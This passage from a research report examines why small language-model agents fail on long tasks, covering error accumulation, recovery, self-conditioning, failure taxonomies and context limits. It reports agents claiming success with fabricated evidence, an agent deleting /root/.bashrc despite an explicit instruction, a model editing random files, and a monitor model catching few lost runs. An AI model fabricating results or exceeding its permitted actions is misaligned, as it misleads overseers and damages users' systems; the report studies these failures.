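With k = 1, this is the half-life formula. A lower k means that failures come mostly early. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, whose success falls off more slowly on very long tasks. The choice of k matters a great deal at high reliability. For a small model with a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours, the earlier guess for a 12-month lag, the two versions give:

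| Success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 80% | 52 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 25 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 2.3 minutes | 8 seconds |

The last row is not a serious prediction, because nobody knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k, and Ord notes that the 99% horizons they imply differ by a factor of 20.

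It's also doubtful that the failure rate really falls during a task. If an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks of any length and 8 hours on the other half, it succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 6% at eight hours, so the failure rate seems to fall. But it is constant within every task, and the apparent fall comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks.

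Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve of METR's usual form cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs provide more evidence. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. If failures become more likely late in a task, the agent is more likely to succeed in both one-hour runs than in the single two-hour run.

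Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five frontier models point to a rising failure rate. The newer release gives weaker evidence of a rise, and that evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. Even a clear rise would be ambiguous, because a task's difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it.

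### What recovery changes

An agent that notices a mistake can often undo it. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the recovery rate, the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. Only unrepaired errors ruin the task, so:

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))^n

For a 100-step task, this gives:

| Error rate per step | No recovery | 50% recovery | 90% recovery |
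|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 2% | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 1% | 37% | 61% | 90% |

An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps and fixes 90% of them is left with errors on 0.5% of steps, half as many as an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and fixes none. Raising the recovery rate from zero to 90% has the same effect as cutting the error rate tenfold. Each further percentage point of recovery removes a larger share of the remaining errors, and going from 90% to 95% halves them.

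Recovery may also be easier to improve. Making a tenth as many errors probably takes a much better model, while noticing an error may only take a failed test or an error message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which an agent moves between working, contaminated and failed states. With the paper's illustrative settings, long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers.

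However, the same paper cites 2,518 recorded agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Small models in particular tend to repeat a call that has just failed, which is the subject of *Feedback That Backfires* (2026).

The formula leaves out the steps needed to fix errors. At a 5% error rate, a 100-step task produces about five errors, and if each takes four steps to fix, the task grows by about a fifth. That is manageable unless the agent is close to a time limit or the fixes cause new errors.

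Very long runs require a much lower rate of unrepaired errors. An agent that takes 300 actions a day passes 10,000 in about a month. To have an even chance of completing 10,000 steps without an unrepaired error, it can leave only about 0.007% of steps wrong. If it makes errors on 5% of steps, it must repair 99.86% of them. For self-maintenance, however, only errors that permanently stop the agent matter. A badly named log file can stay uncorrected for months without harm, so the real requirement is probably much looser.

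### The running-total experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep executing a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote down only the new total. They tested Qwen3 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion, running each model 100 times.

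All but the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes after 15 turns.

The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when each was the whole task, but they had trouble doing both while keeping a running total. An agent has to do something similar during a repair when it keeps track of which packages it has already changed.

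Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which breaks the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so the decline was partly due to length alone. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose. They use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

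Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, did worse when the history contained errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results, but deleting older turns helped.

Reasoning before each answer made the largest difference. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Current small models reason by default, so self-conditioning may affect them much less. But the experiment removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be one reason that reasoning helped. Qwen3.8-27B normally keeps its earlier reasoning, which could allow old mistakes to affect later answers.

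Keeping a running total is also very different from real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. I treat those figures as rough upper estimates, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew the right answer.

### Later tests

Serval (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using 4-bit versions of the Qwen3 models with reasoning off. Each model processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it wrote a running count, copied a code, added two numbers and flagged the code if it had seen it before.

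A single per-step accuracy would have hidden large differences in the 8B model's error rates between these jobs and over the course of the run. In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors. Its copying and adding errors stayed at around 0.4% per step. Its errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second, partly because the hardest duplicates, from 150 or 300 records earlier, could only appear late.

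Larger models were much better at spotting duplicates. Late in the run, the error rate was 1.3% per step for the 8B model, 0.16% for the 14B and 0.05% for the 32B, though the 32B figure is based on only two errors. By the p^n formula, the 8B model would have a 27% chance of completing 100 such steps without an error, and the 32B model about a 95% chance.

Serval's results are less clear on self-conditioning. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the rate of duplicate errors still rose late in the run, so past errors can't be the whole explanation. However, that check had only five late errors on each of two machines.

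Another of Serval's tests comes closer to measuring recovery. Serval added 10 to the model's count at one step, and in all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), a model that predicts how a program will run could track the program's state for hundreds of steps when it was given the correct commands. When it had to generate the commands itself, it usually failed by producing a wrong one, which made everything after it wrong.

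In a real agent, a mistake changes the machine as well as the model's record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that experiments on self-conditioning had edited only the record and had no environment. As its title suggests, removing a mistake from the record can backfire if the mistake is still on the disk. For example, if the record no longer shows a bad edit to a configuration file, the agent has lost its best clue about why the server won't start.

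### Are long tasks harder than their parts?

A low score on long tasks doesn't show that length itself causes trouble. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that makes four repairs, each with an 80% chance of success. Accumulation alone predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, something else is making the later repairs harder. They propose measuring the difference as a "horizon residual":

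residual = ln(expected success ÷ observed success)

In the example, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) = 1.41. A residual of zero means that the agent's performance on the short stages fully explains its performance on the long task. A negative residual means that the agent does better on the long task than the short stages suggest, perhaps because it recovers from errors.

Peng and colleagues make a proposal and report no measurements of their own, so their paper doesn't settle whether long tasks are harder. The most useful result they cite is from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same codebase. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Their earlier mistakes evidently made later bugs harder to fix.

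*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that errors added up less over a chain of subtasks than the scores on single subtasks would predict. It tested 19 frontier and open-weight models on requests to simulated web services, both singly and in chains of 20. Models passed 93% of the single subtasks and 74% of the chains, excluding chains that no model passed. The chain score was 33 points higher than the product of the subtask scores, which is the pass rate expected if errors were independent.

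This is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks. Few of the subtasks depended on one another, and the grading checked only the final result and the earlier results it needed. The median successful run used 14 calls for a nominal 20 subtasks, so agents were skipping work that the p^n formula counted. Also, in 77% of the failures on these chains, the agent had put the system into the correct state and then reported the answer wrongly at the end.

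Models can carry out long chains of dependent steps with suitable support. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard calculation for fingerprinting files, in 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. If the model can't recover from errors, it needs 99.65% accuracy per call to have even a 50% chance of finishing.

### Accumulated errors or missing ability

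On a 100-step task, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes about 37% of the time. An agent with a 99.9% chance on 99 of the steps but only a 40% chance on the remaining one finishes about 36% of the time, so their benchmark scores would be nearly the same. Adding 100 routine steps would lower the first agent's success rate to 13% but the second's only to 33%. Better checking throughout the run would help the first agent most, while the second mainly needs to improve at the step it often fails.

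The running-total experiment supports the view that small models fail at long tasks because small errors add up, since they failed at a task made entirely of steps they could do. Another explanation is that they lack the ability to do some steps, because real tasks contain a few that are much harder than the rest.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found both patterns in puzzles. They gave models the solution method and asked for one move at a time, with no history to mislead them. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, and voting between several answers worked well. In a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, most moves had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. Voting often failed on those moves because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so a second model might get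 past a move where the first is stuck.

The most direct way to tell the explanations apart is to restart the agent from a correct state just before the step it failed. If it now succeeds, earlier errors probably caused the failure. If it fails repeatedly, the step is probably too hard for it. ChainSWE comes close to this test. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same system had solved when it started from correct code, and the rest were on bugs it failed even then. Inherited mistakes may therefore explain up to about half of the failures, though some of the 318 were probably due to chance.

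If independent slips were the main cause of failure, an agent would pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected by chance. This suggests that the outcome depends more on the particular task than on luck. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent whose accumulated errors reduced its chance of success to 0.6% would also fail nearly every time.

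For small models, AgentFloor's short tasks are more informative. Its tasks that chain one result into the next allow four steps, and Gemma 4 26B passed 73% of them. If accumulation were the only problem, and the agents used all the steps allowed, that result would predict the scores on the longer tiers:

| Step limit | Gemma 4 26B, predicted | Gemma 4 26B, actual | GPT-5, predicted | GPT-5, actual |
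|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62% | 53% | 74% | 51% |
| 8 | 53% | 40% | 67% | 42% |
| 10 | 46% | 0% | 61% | 10% |

Accumulated errors roughly explain Gemma's results at six and eight steps, but not its score of zero at ten. Only the ten-step tasks require planning, so Gemma more likely fails them because it lacks that ability. Such a gap can be easy to close, though. Ministral-3 8B improved after being reminded to submit its answer.

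*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in about 43% of failed runs, the failure builds up gradually, with no single turning point. When there is a turning point, the visible error may still come several steps after its cause.

Small models probably fail short, difficult tasks mostly because they lack the ability, and accumulated errors should matter more as runs get longer and more routine. An agent keeping a server running would face both problems, since the work is mostly routine but occasionally includes something hard, such as an unfamiliar driver conflict. To measure how much each problem contributes to failures, someone could save the machine's state throughout a long maintenance run and restart a model that runs on a consumer GPU from corrected versions of those states. Apparently nobody has done this yet.

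## The ways small models fail in an agent loop

Small models mostly fail in the same ways as large ones, but more often. They repeat themselves, break instructions and accept weak evidence that a job is done. Malformed tool calls are more specific to weak models and seem to be getting rarer. The worst failures for an agent working alone are those that produce no error message, because the agent can't fix a mistake it hasn't detected.

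### Labelling failed runs

Researchers study these failures by sorting transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote, ran and saw. There are usually too many for people to read, so a large model does much of the sorting.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they added subtasks, success rates held up at first and then dropped sharply. A judge model sorted the failures into seven categories. Four categories made up 72.5% of failures: misreading the environment, misreading the instruction, planning badly and building on an earlier mistake. The other three were forgetting, running out of memory and making false assumptions.

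These categories are somewhat ambiguous. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures scored 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.84, but it was compared with only one person, so it may have matched that person's own reading of the categories.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) checked their labels more thoroughly in *Failure as a Process*, which covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful Terminal-Bench runs by seven large models from 2025, in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94.

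Neither study includes a model that fits on a gaming graphics card. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares two that do, Qwen3.5-9B and its terminal-trained version Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, an open model about eighty times larger. GPT-5 labelled a sample of each model's failures on Terminal-Bench Lite. The most frequent faults for all three models included repeating a step, disobeying the task's specification and failing to check the result properly. Each appeared in a larger share of the small models' failures than of GLM-5.2's.

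Those shares understate the difference, because small models also fail more often. Qwen3.5-9B failed 58% of its attempts and GLM-5.2 failed 27%. So a fault that appeared in the same share of both models' failures would affect about twice as many of the small model's attempts. A 27B model would presumably fall in between, but apparently nobody has labelled runs from current 27B models this way.

### Malformed and wrong tool calls

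*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) used GPT-5 to sort failed runs by cause. Qwen3-32B had the highest rate of tool errors of any model tested, at 42.0%. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, also found that weaker models produced more malformed actions. On AgentFloor's planning tasks, Gemma 4 26B often called tools that didn't exist, while GPT-5 never did.

Complicated formats seem to hurt small models most. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% on Terminal-Bench Lite in a harness designed for small models but only 25% in OpenHands, which offers several tools, each with its own format. Terminus 2 was the best harness for GLM-5.2 and the worst for Tmax-9B. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with its complex format and with sending keystrokes to a live terminal.

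A malformed call usually wastes only one step, but a valid call with the wrong contents can do more damage. In a coding test by the consultancy EPAM, Gemma 4 26B edited random files, and the harness didn't stop it because the calls were valid.

Malformed tool calls have probably declined more than any other failure. The software vendor MindStudio cites a tester who saw no failed tool calls in a session of several hours with Qwen3.8-27B. That is only one session, and the Hugging Face user mentioned earlier asked about calls failing one time in ten with the same model. A faulty template or server could explain the difference.

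### Repeating the same action

The best descriptions of looping come from a practitioner rather than a study. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes running into two kinds of loop while using Qwen3.6-27B in a small software business.

In one case, Ellis asked which commands to add to the company's command-line tool. The model made some reasonable suggestions, then repeated the same few for about half an hour, numbering them past 70. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so each repetition makes the next one more likely.

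The other kind of loop starts when the model reaches the limit of its ability. Ellis asked for a small Python program, and the first version had faulty indentation. The model identified the error but corrupted the file while trying to fix it. It then kept trying without requesting help, even though its output included complaints that it didn't know how to fix it.

Ellis says looping and invented facts show up most when the model is compressed to fit a consumer GPU. But the half-hour loop happened on a 96 GB workstation card, where Ellis ran the model at 8 bits with an uncompressed context, so compression can't be the whole cause. More looping also coincided with turning the model's reasoning back on.

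Large models get stuck too. Zhao and colleagues recorded what agents mostly did after the point from which they never recovered:

| Behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could no longer help | 28% | 15% | 9 |
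| Claimed success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wastes the most steps, and it is harder to detect than plain repetition because each attempt looks different.

The smallest models are the most likely to keep going until the harness stops them. In *WorldBench*, EuroLLM-9B had the highest share of failures from hitting the step limit, at 43%. When stronger models failed, they more often finished with a wrong answer.

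Newer small models still sometimes loop. *User Reports Issues Using Qwen 3.8 27B for Agentic Coding in VSCode*, a second-hand summary of one developer's post, describes loops and unfinished tasks with a 6-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B on two gaming graphics cards.

### Reading files without editing them

Some agents explore a codebase and appear to understand the problem but never change any code. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini did this in the first independent test of real coding work, which ranked it below Qwen3.8-27B. Other early testers said it sometimes skipped edits. These are informal, second-hand reports from the week after the model's release.

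Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling 2 Mini, reports that the model resolves 48.2% of tasks on DeepSWE 1.1, ahead of Qwen3.8-27B. An agent that never edited a file would score zero on that benchmark, so the model's failure to edit files probably depends on the harness or the server settings.

There are at least two ways this could happen. The model might describe the change in ordinary text instead of calling the editing tool, which usually ends the run. Or it might attempt edits in a format it handles badly. In *Agent Harness Research*, a set of experiments by an individual researcher, the harness accepted edits from OpenAI's GPT-OSS on 27 of 60 tasks when the model replaced exact text. When the model had to write a diff, a list of lines to add and remove, the harness accepted none. (An accepted edit has only been applied. It may not fix anything.)

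The opposite fault, editing before reading enough, is better documented. *IDE-Bench* (2026) found it in 73–92% of runs by Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok Code Fast 1, with 290 to 352 occurrences per model. Frontier models such as GPT-5.2 had 8 to 30 each. Both Llama models are too large to run on a gaming graphics card, so this difference reflects training at least as much as size.

### Losing a constraint

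An agent can lose an instruction because the harness cut it from the context, or because the model stops following it while it is still there. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate failures. In one of their examples of the second, a user told an agent not to modify sensitive system files, and the instruction was still in context when the agent wrote and ran a script that deleted `/root/.bashrc`, a file of shell settings.

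Such lapses are more likely with long inputs, but they also happen in short runs. Zhao and colleagues looked for the error that decided the outcome of each failed run. In 14.9% of these runs, the error was ignoring or forgetting an explicit requirement.

*SWE-Compass* (2025) reports a higher figure for a broader category. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify 600 failed runs from each of three large models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, and attributed 30–34% of the failures to misread requirements. This category includes requirements the agent never understood and those it lost track of during the run.

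If an agent that looks after its own server forgets a rule never to delete the folder that holds its weights, it could delete them when the disk fills up and it writes a clean-up script.

### Inventing files and results

When a model lacks a fact, it tends to write something plausible. Ellis asked a 4-bit Qwen model on an RTX 3090 to examine a machine "from every angle". The model read files one by one until its context was full, then started inventing file names and tool calls. It wrote the folder name `faas-netes` as `faaned`. When Ellis asked for only a quick look at who used the machine and what for, the model wrote a clear report.

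More often, an agent acts on an assumption without checking it. Such false premises caused 30.7% of the decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' study, more than any other cause. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It ran its command with `sudo`, which gives a command administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". This meant only that `sudo` wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder in its home directory instead.

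Agents also invent results. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success with fabricated evidence. This usually began after the run was already lost, so fabrication is mostly a response to failure. But it also hides the failure from anyone who might have fixed it.

Ellis found smaller errors of this kind in business data. An earlier local model counted 27.3K as 273,000, and Ellis caught the mistake only by checking the work closely.

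### Declaring success and stopping early

Most agents check their work, but often with a test that can't fail. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) summarizes Terminal-Bench's list of failure types, which separates missing verification, such as displaying a script instead of running it, from weak verification, which overlooks a stated requirement. Gemini's verification of the shared folder was weak. The agent finished by inspecting the folder's permissions, which were all correct, but didn't check whether the folder was in the right place.

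Small models are particularly bad at judging their own work. On a task called mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. When Suvarna and colleagues showed it the transcripts, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes. GLM-5.2, given the same transcripts, identified the one successful attempt.

Each model also estimated its chance of success before it started. On Terminal-Bench Lite, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on average, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance on one task that it failed in all 32 attempts. An agent this overconfident has little reason to make a backup before a risky change.

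Stopping early doesn't seem to be mainly a small-model problem. On AgentFloor's planning tasks, GPT-5 often stopped before finishing, while Gemma 4 26B more often ran out of steps. The opposite fault, continuing after the task is finished or hopeless, appeared in similar shares of failures for the 9B models and GLM-5.2.

### Which failures depend on size

In large models, Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misusing information that the agent already had or could easily have checked. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and the rest from the environment. Small models probably have a larger share of knowledge failures, because the number of facts a model can store depends mostly on its total parameters, as Thinking Machines notes about its own model. A small model can look up a fact it lacks, but only if it recognizes that it lacks it.

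How much missing knowledge matters also depends on the task. Missing knowledge caused 24.0% of decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs but only 5–8% of the coding failures in *SWE-Compass*. The studies define the category differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, terminal work involves many obscure commands and configuration files, which puts a small model at a disadvantage when it has to maintain a server.

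Small models' basic competence has improved quickly between generations. *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (2026) reports that in December 2025, frontier models completed a simple code-editing task 80–100% of the time, while every model the author could run comfortably on a laptop scored zero. By September 2026, Granite 4.2 8B could do a simpler version of the task 8 times out of 10. Because the task changed, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

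Looping and weak checking show less sign of progress. To measure any progress, someone would have to label runs by Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B on the same tasks with the same failure categories.

### Visible and silent failures

Whether an agent can recover depends partly on what it sees after a mistake:

| Failure | Usual first sign |
|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | An error message on the same step |
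| Invented file name | An error when the agent tries to open the file |
| Repeated action | The same output again |
| No edit made | Tests that still fail, if the agent runs them |
| Lost constraint | None, unless a check covers it |
| Invented result | None |
| Weak check | None, because the check passes |
| Stopping early | None, because the run is over |

An agent may see signs of a mistake and still not recover from it. In Zhao and colleagues' data, error signals appeared about as often in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). When signals appeared, agents responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Mistakes were common throughout, and 71% of successful runs included at least one that the agent recovered from.

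Silent errors give the agent nothing to respond to. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository with a command that failed without printing anything. It assumed the command had worked and spent the next 20 or so steps building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

That delay was unusually long, but the pattern is typical. In the median failed run, the decisive error came at step 7 and the first visible sign of it at about step 16. Half of the runs were already unrecoverable by about step 12, so it was usually too late to recover once the error became visible.

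A second model watching the run is of limited help. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each was already lost. It caught 18.2% of the lost runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. The requirements helped most with constraints the agent had ignored, raising detection from 3% to 22%. A small model monitoring its own run would probably do worse, given how Qwen3.5-9B rated its own attempts.

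Silent errors also limit the recovery rate. If a tenth of an agent's errors leave no trace, it can repair at most 90% of its errors, however well it handles error messages. The only way to raise that limit is to expose silent errors with checks that test the result directly.

A self-maintaining agent clearly needs such a check for its backups. If the second disk has come loose, a backup script may write its copy to an ordinary folder on the first disk and report no error. The agent would not find out until the first disk failed, and the backup would be lost with it.

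## How much of a long run a small model can use

Qwen3.8-27B has a context window of 262,144 tokens, or about 200,000 English words, and users can extend it to a million tokens. An agent that works for hours can fill even a window this size. Its performance then depends on how much of the text the model can use accurately and on what the harness does when the window is full.

### Accepted, trained and effective length

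A model's accepted length is the most text that it and its server will accept. Its trained length is the length of the texts it learned from. Its effective context length is the longest text on which it still does a given job to a given standard, so it varies by job.

Developers train models on very long texts only late in training and in small amounts, so the models get little training at their full context length. According to *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team's 375B model first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. It then trained on another 1.9 trillion in three stages, with sequences of 32,000, 128,000 and finally 512,000 tokens. Most of that 1.9 trillion was used in the 32,000 stage. The 7B and 3.7B models went through the same four stages.

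*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on tracking a value through six variable assignments, with 30 trials at each text length. The 8B model had become less accurate by 16,000 tokens, about half of the 32,768 that Qwen3 models accept without context extension (*TrajLong*, 2026). The 14B and 32B models were still correct at 28,000 tokens, the longest text in the test.

### Stretching the window with YaRN

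Qwen3.8-27B, like most current models, marks each token's position by rotation. In each attention head that keeps a full record of past tokens, 32 pairs of numbers rotate by angles that grow with the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles shows how far apart they are. The fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, which is enough to separate neighbouring words. Qwen's published settings imply that the slowest turns only about 2.5 degrees over the full 262,144-token context.

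At token 1,000,000 the slowest hand would reach about 9.5 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training, so the model could misjudge distances. YaRN, a rescaling method, makes the slow hands turn more slowly. With a factor of 4, the slowest hand reaches only 2.4 degrees at token 1,000,000, which is within the range covered in training. The fast hands keep their normal speed, so the model can still tell neighbouring words apart.

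Common server programs apply the same YaRN scaling factor to every text, however short. The slowly rotating parts of the position encodings for two tokens 10,000 places apart then differ by a smaller angle than they did in training. Qwen warns that this may hurt performance on shorter texts. It recommends turning YaRN on only when necessary and using the smallest factor that works, such as 2 for texts of about 524,288 tokens.

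Most people with a gaming PC won't need it. By the earlier estimate, a single 24 GB card runs out of memory at around 100,000 tokens. A million tokens would take 65.5 GB at 16 bits per number, or about 16.4 GB at 4 bits. Two cards could hold the 4-bit version, with some loss of accuracy.

### How an agent fills its context

Suppose each step adds 3,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and output. The native window then lasts:

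262,144 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 87 steps

At 300 steps a day, the pace assumed earlier for a self-maintaining agent, that is less than a working day:

| Context available | Steps | Time at 300 steps a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens (one 24 GB card) | 33 | 2.7 hours |
| 262,144 tokens (native) | 87 | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 tokens (with YaRN) | 333 | 27 hours |

A single hard problem could use up the space much faster, since Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning alone.

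Failure also makes the context longer. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with reasoning on accumulated an average of 44,400 tokens in successful Terminal-Bench runs and 79,200 in failed ones. Failed commands add error messages and diagnostic output, and the agent then takes more turns. Long contexts and failure therefore tend to occur together even if length does no harm, so only an experiment that varies the length can show whether length itself causes failures.

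### What a harness does when the window fills

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats task length and context length as independent, because a harness can run a long task in a short context window by discarding or condensing earlier content. Both methods lose some information.

The simplest way to fit a long run into a model's context window is to cut the oldest text. This can remove the owner's original instructions and facts the agent may need again. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) found in *LOCA-bench* that models with shorter windows had to repeat tool calls to recover information that had been cut.

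Many harnesses instead ask the model to summarise the run so far, then replace the history with the summary. The model has to predict which details will matter. A summary might record that the graphics driver now works but omit the version number, which the agent would need if a later update broke the driver. The summary attempt can also fail. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), a mismatched length setting made 98.3% of full-summary attempts fail, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

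Notes saved to files keep their exact wording, but they help only if the agent writes them and later reads them. An old note may also no longer be true.

A harness can also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context and returns a short answer. This saves context space for the main agent, but it doesn't receive the evidence behind the answer, and the sub-agent has only the information the main agent passes on. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness that encouraged delegation, the model sometimes launched sub-agents without the tools they needed, and its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.7%.

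### Tests on long texts

In the oldest common test, a model must find one fact hidden in a long text. The question often shares words with the fact, so the model only has to match them. Chroma points out that high scores on this test gave the impression that models had largely mastered long texts. Scores dropped significantly on NoLiMa, a later test that removed the shared words. RULER, from 2024, added harder tasks such as finding several facts and tracking variables.

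Size matters less on RULER than one might expect. Wizwand's *Long-context Evaluation on RULER ultra-long context official (Context Length Sweep)* lists Qwen3-30B-A3B at 89.1% with 128,000 tokens and 72.8% with a million. Over the same range, Qwen3-235B fell from 93.9% to 84.5%. MiniCPM-SALA, with only 9 billion parameters, fell from 89.4% to 86.3%, the highest score of the three at a million tokens.

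MRCR v2 is harder because the text contains several near-identical items. In the version with eight, a long conversation might include eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce, say, the third poem. These scores come from developers. Qwen published the ones at 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Text length | MRCR v2, eight items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 256K | 93.8% |
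| Qwen3.8-Max | 256K | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 256K | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 128K | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 128K | 44.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 128K | 43.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128K | 13.5% |

The small models do worse than the frontier models, even on texts half as long. Gemma 4 31B scores 22 points higher than the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model, although the two nearly tie on many shorter tests. Gemma 4 scores much higher than Gemma 3, though some of the gain probably comes from reasoning, which Gemma 3 lacked. Qwen's published results for Qwen3.8-27B include no long-context test, so its effective context length is unknown.

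AA-LCR tests reasoning over whole sets of documents. Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote 100 questions, each with about 99,000 tokens of material, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, answered 69% correctly. Kimi K3 ranks first on the revised version, with 88.7% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-LCR v1.1*). Frontier-level models have evidently become good at reading 100,000 tokens at once, but an agent has to gather its own material and act on it.

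### The same task with more text

LOCA-bench tests this directly. In one of its 15 tasks, an agent collects exam times from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while Zeng and colleagues add courses, messages and distractions, so that the relevant tool output grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. They ran each task five times at each length:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
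|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

The two open models start slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 but end far behind it. Neither fits on a gaming graphics card, and the performance of a model small enough to fit would presumably have fallen at least as fast.

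With more text, agents made more mistakes that produced no error message. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop, found no match and stopped, though the shop had more than 200. Another read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

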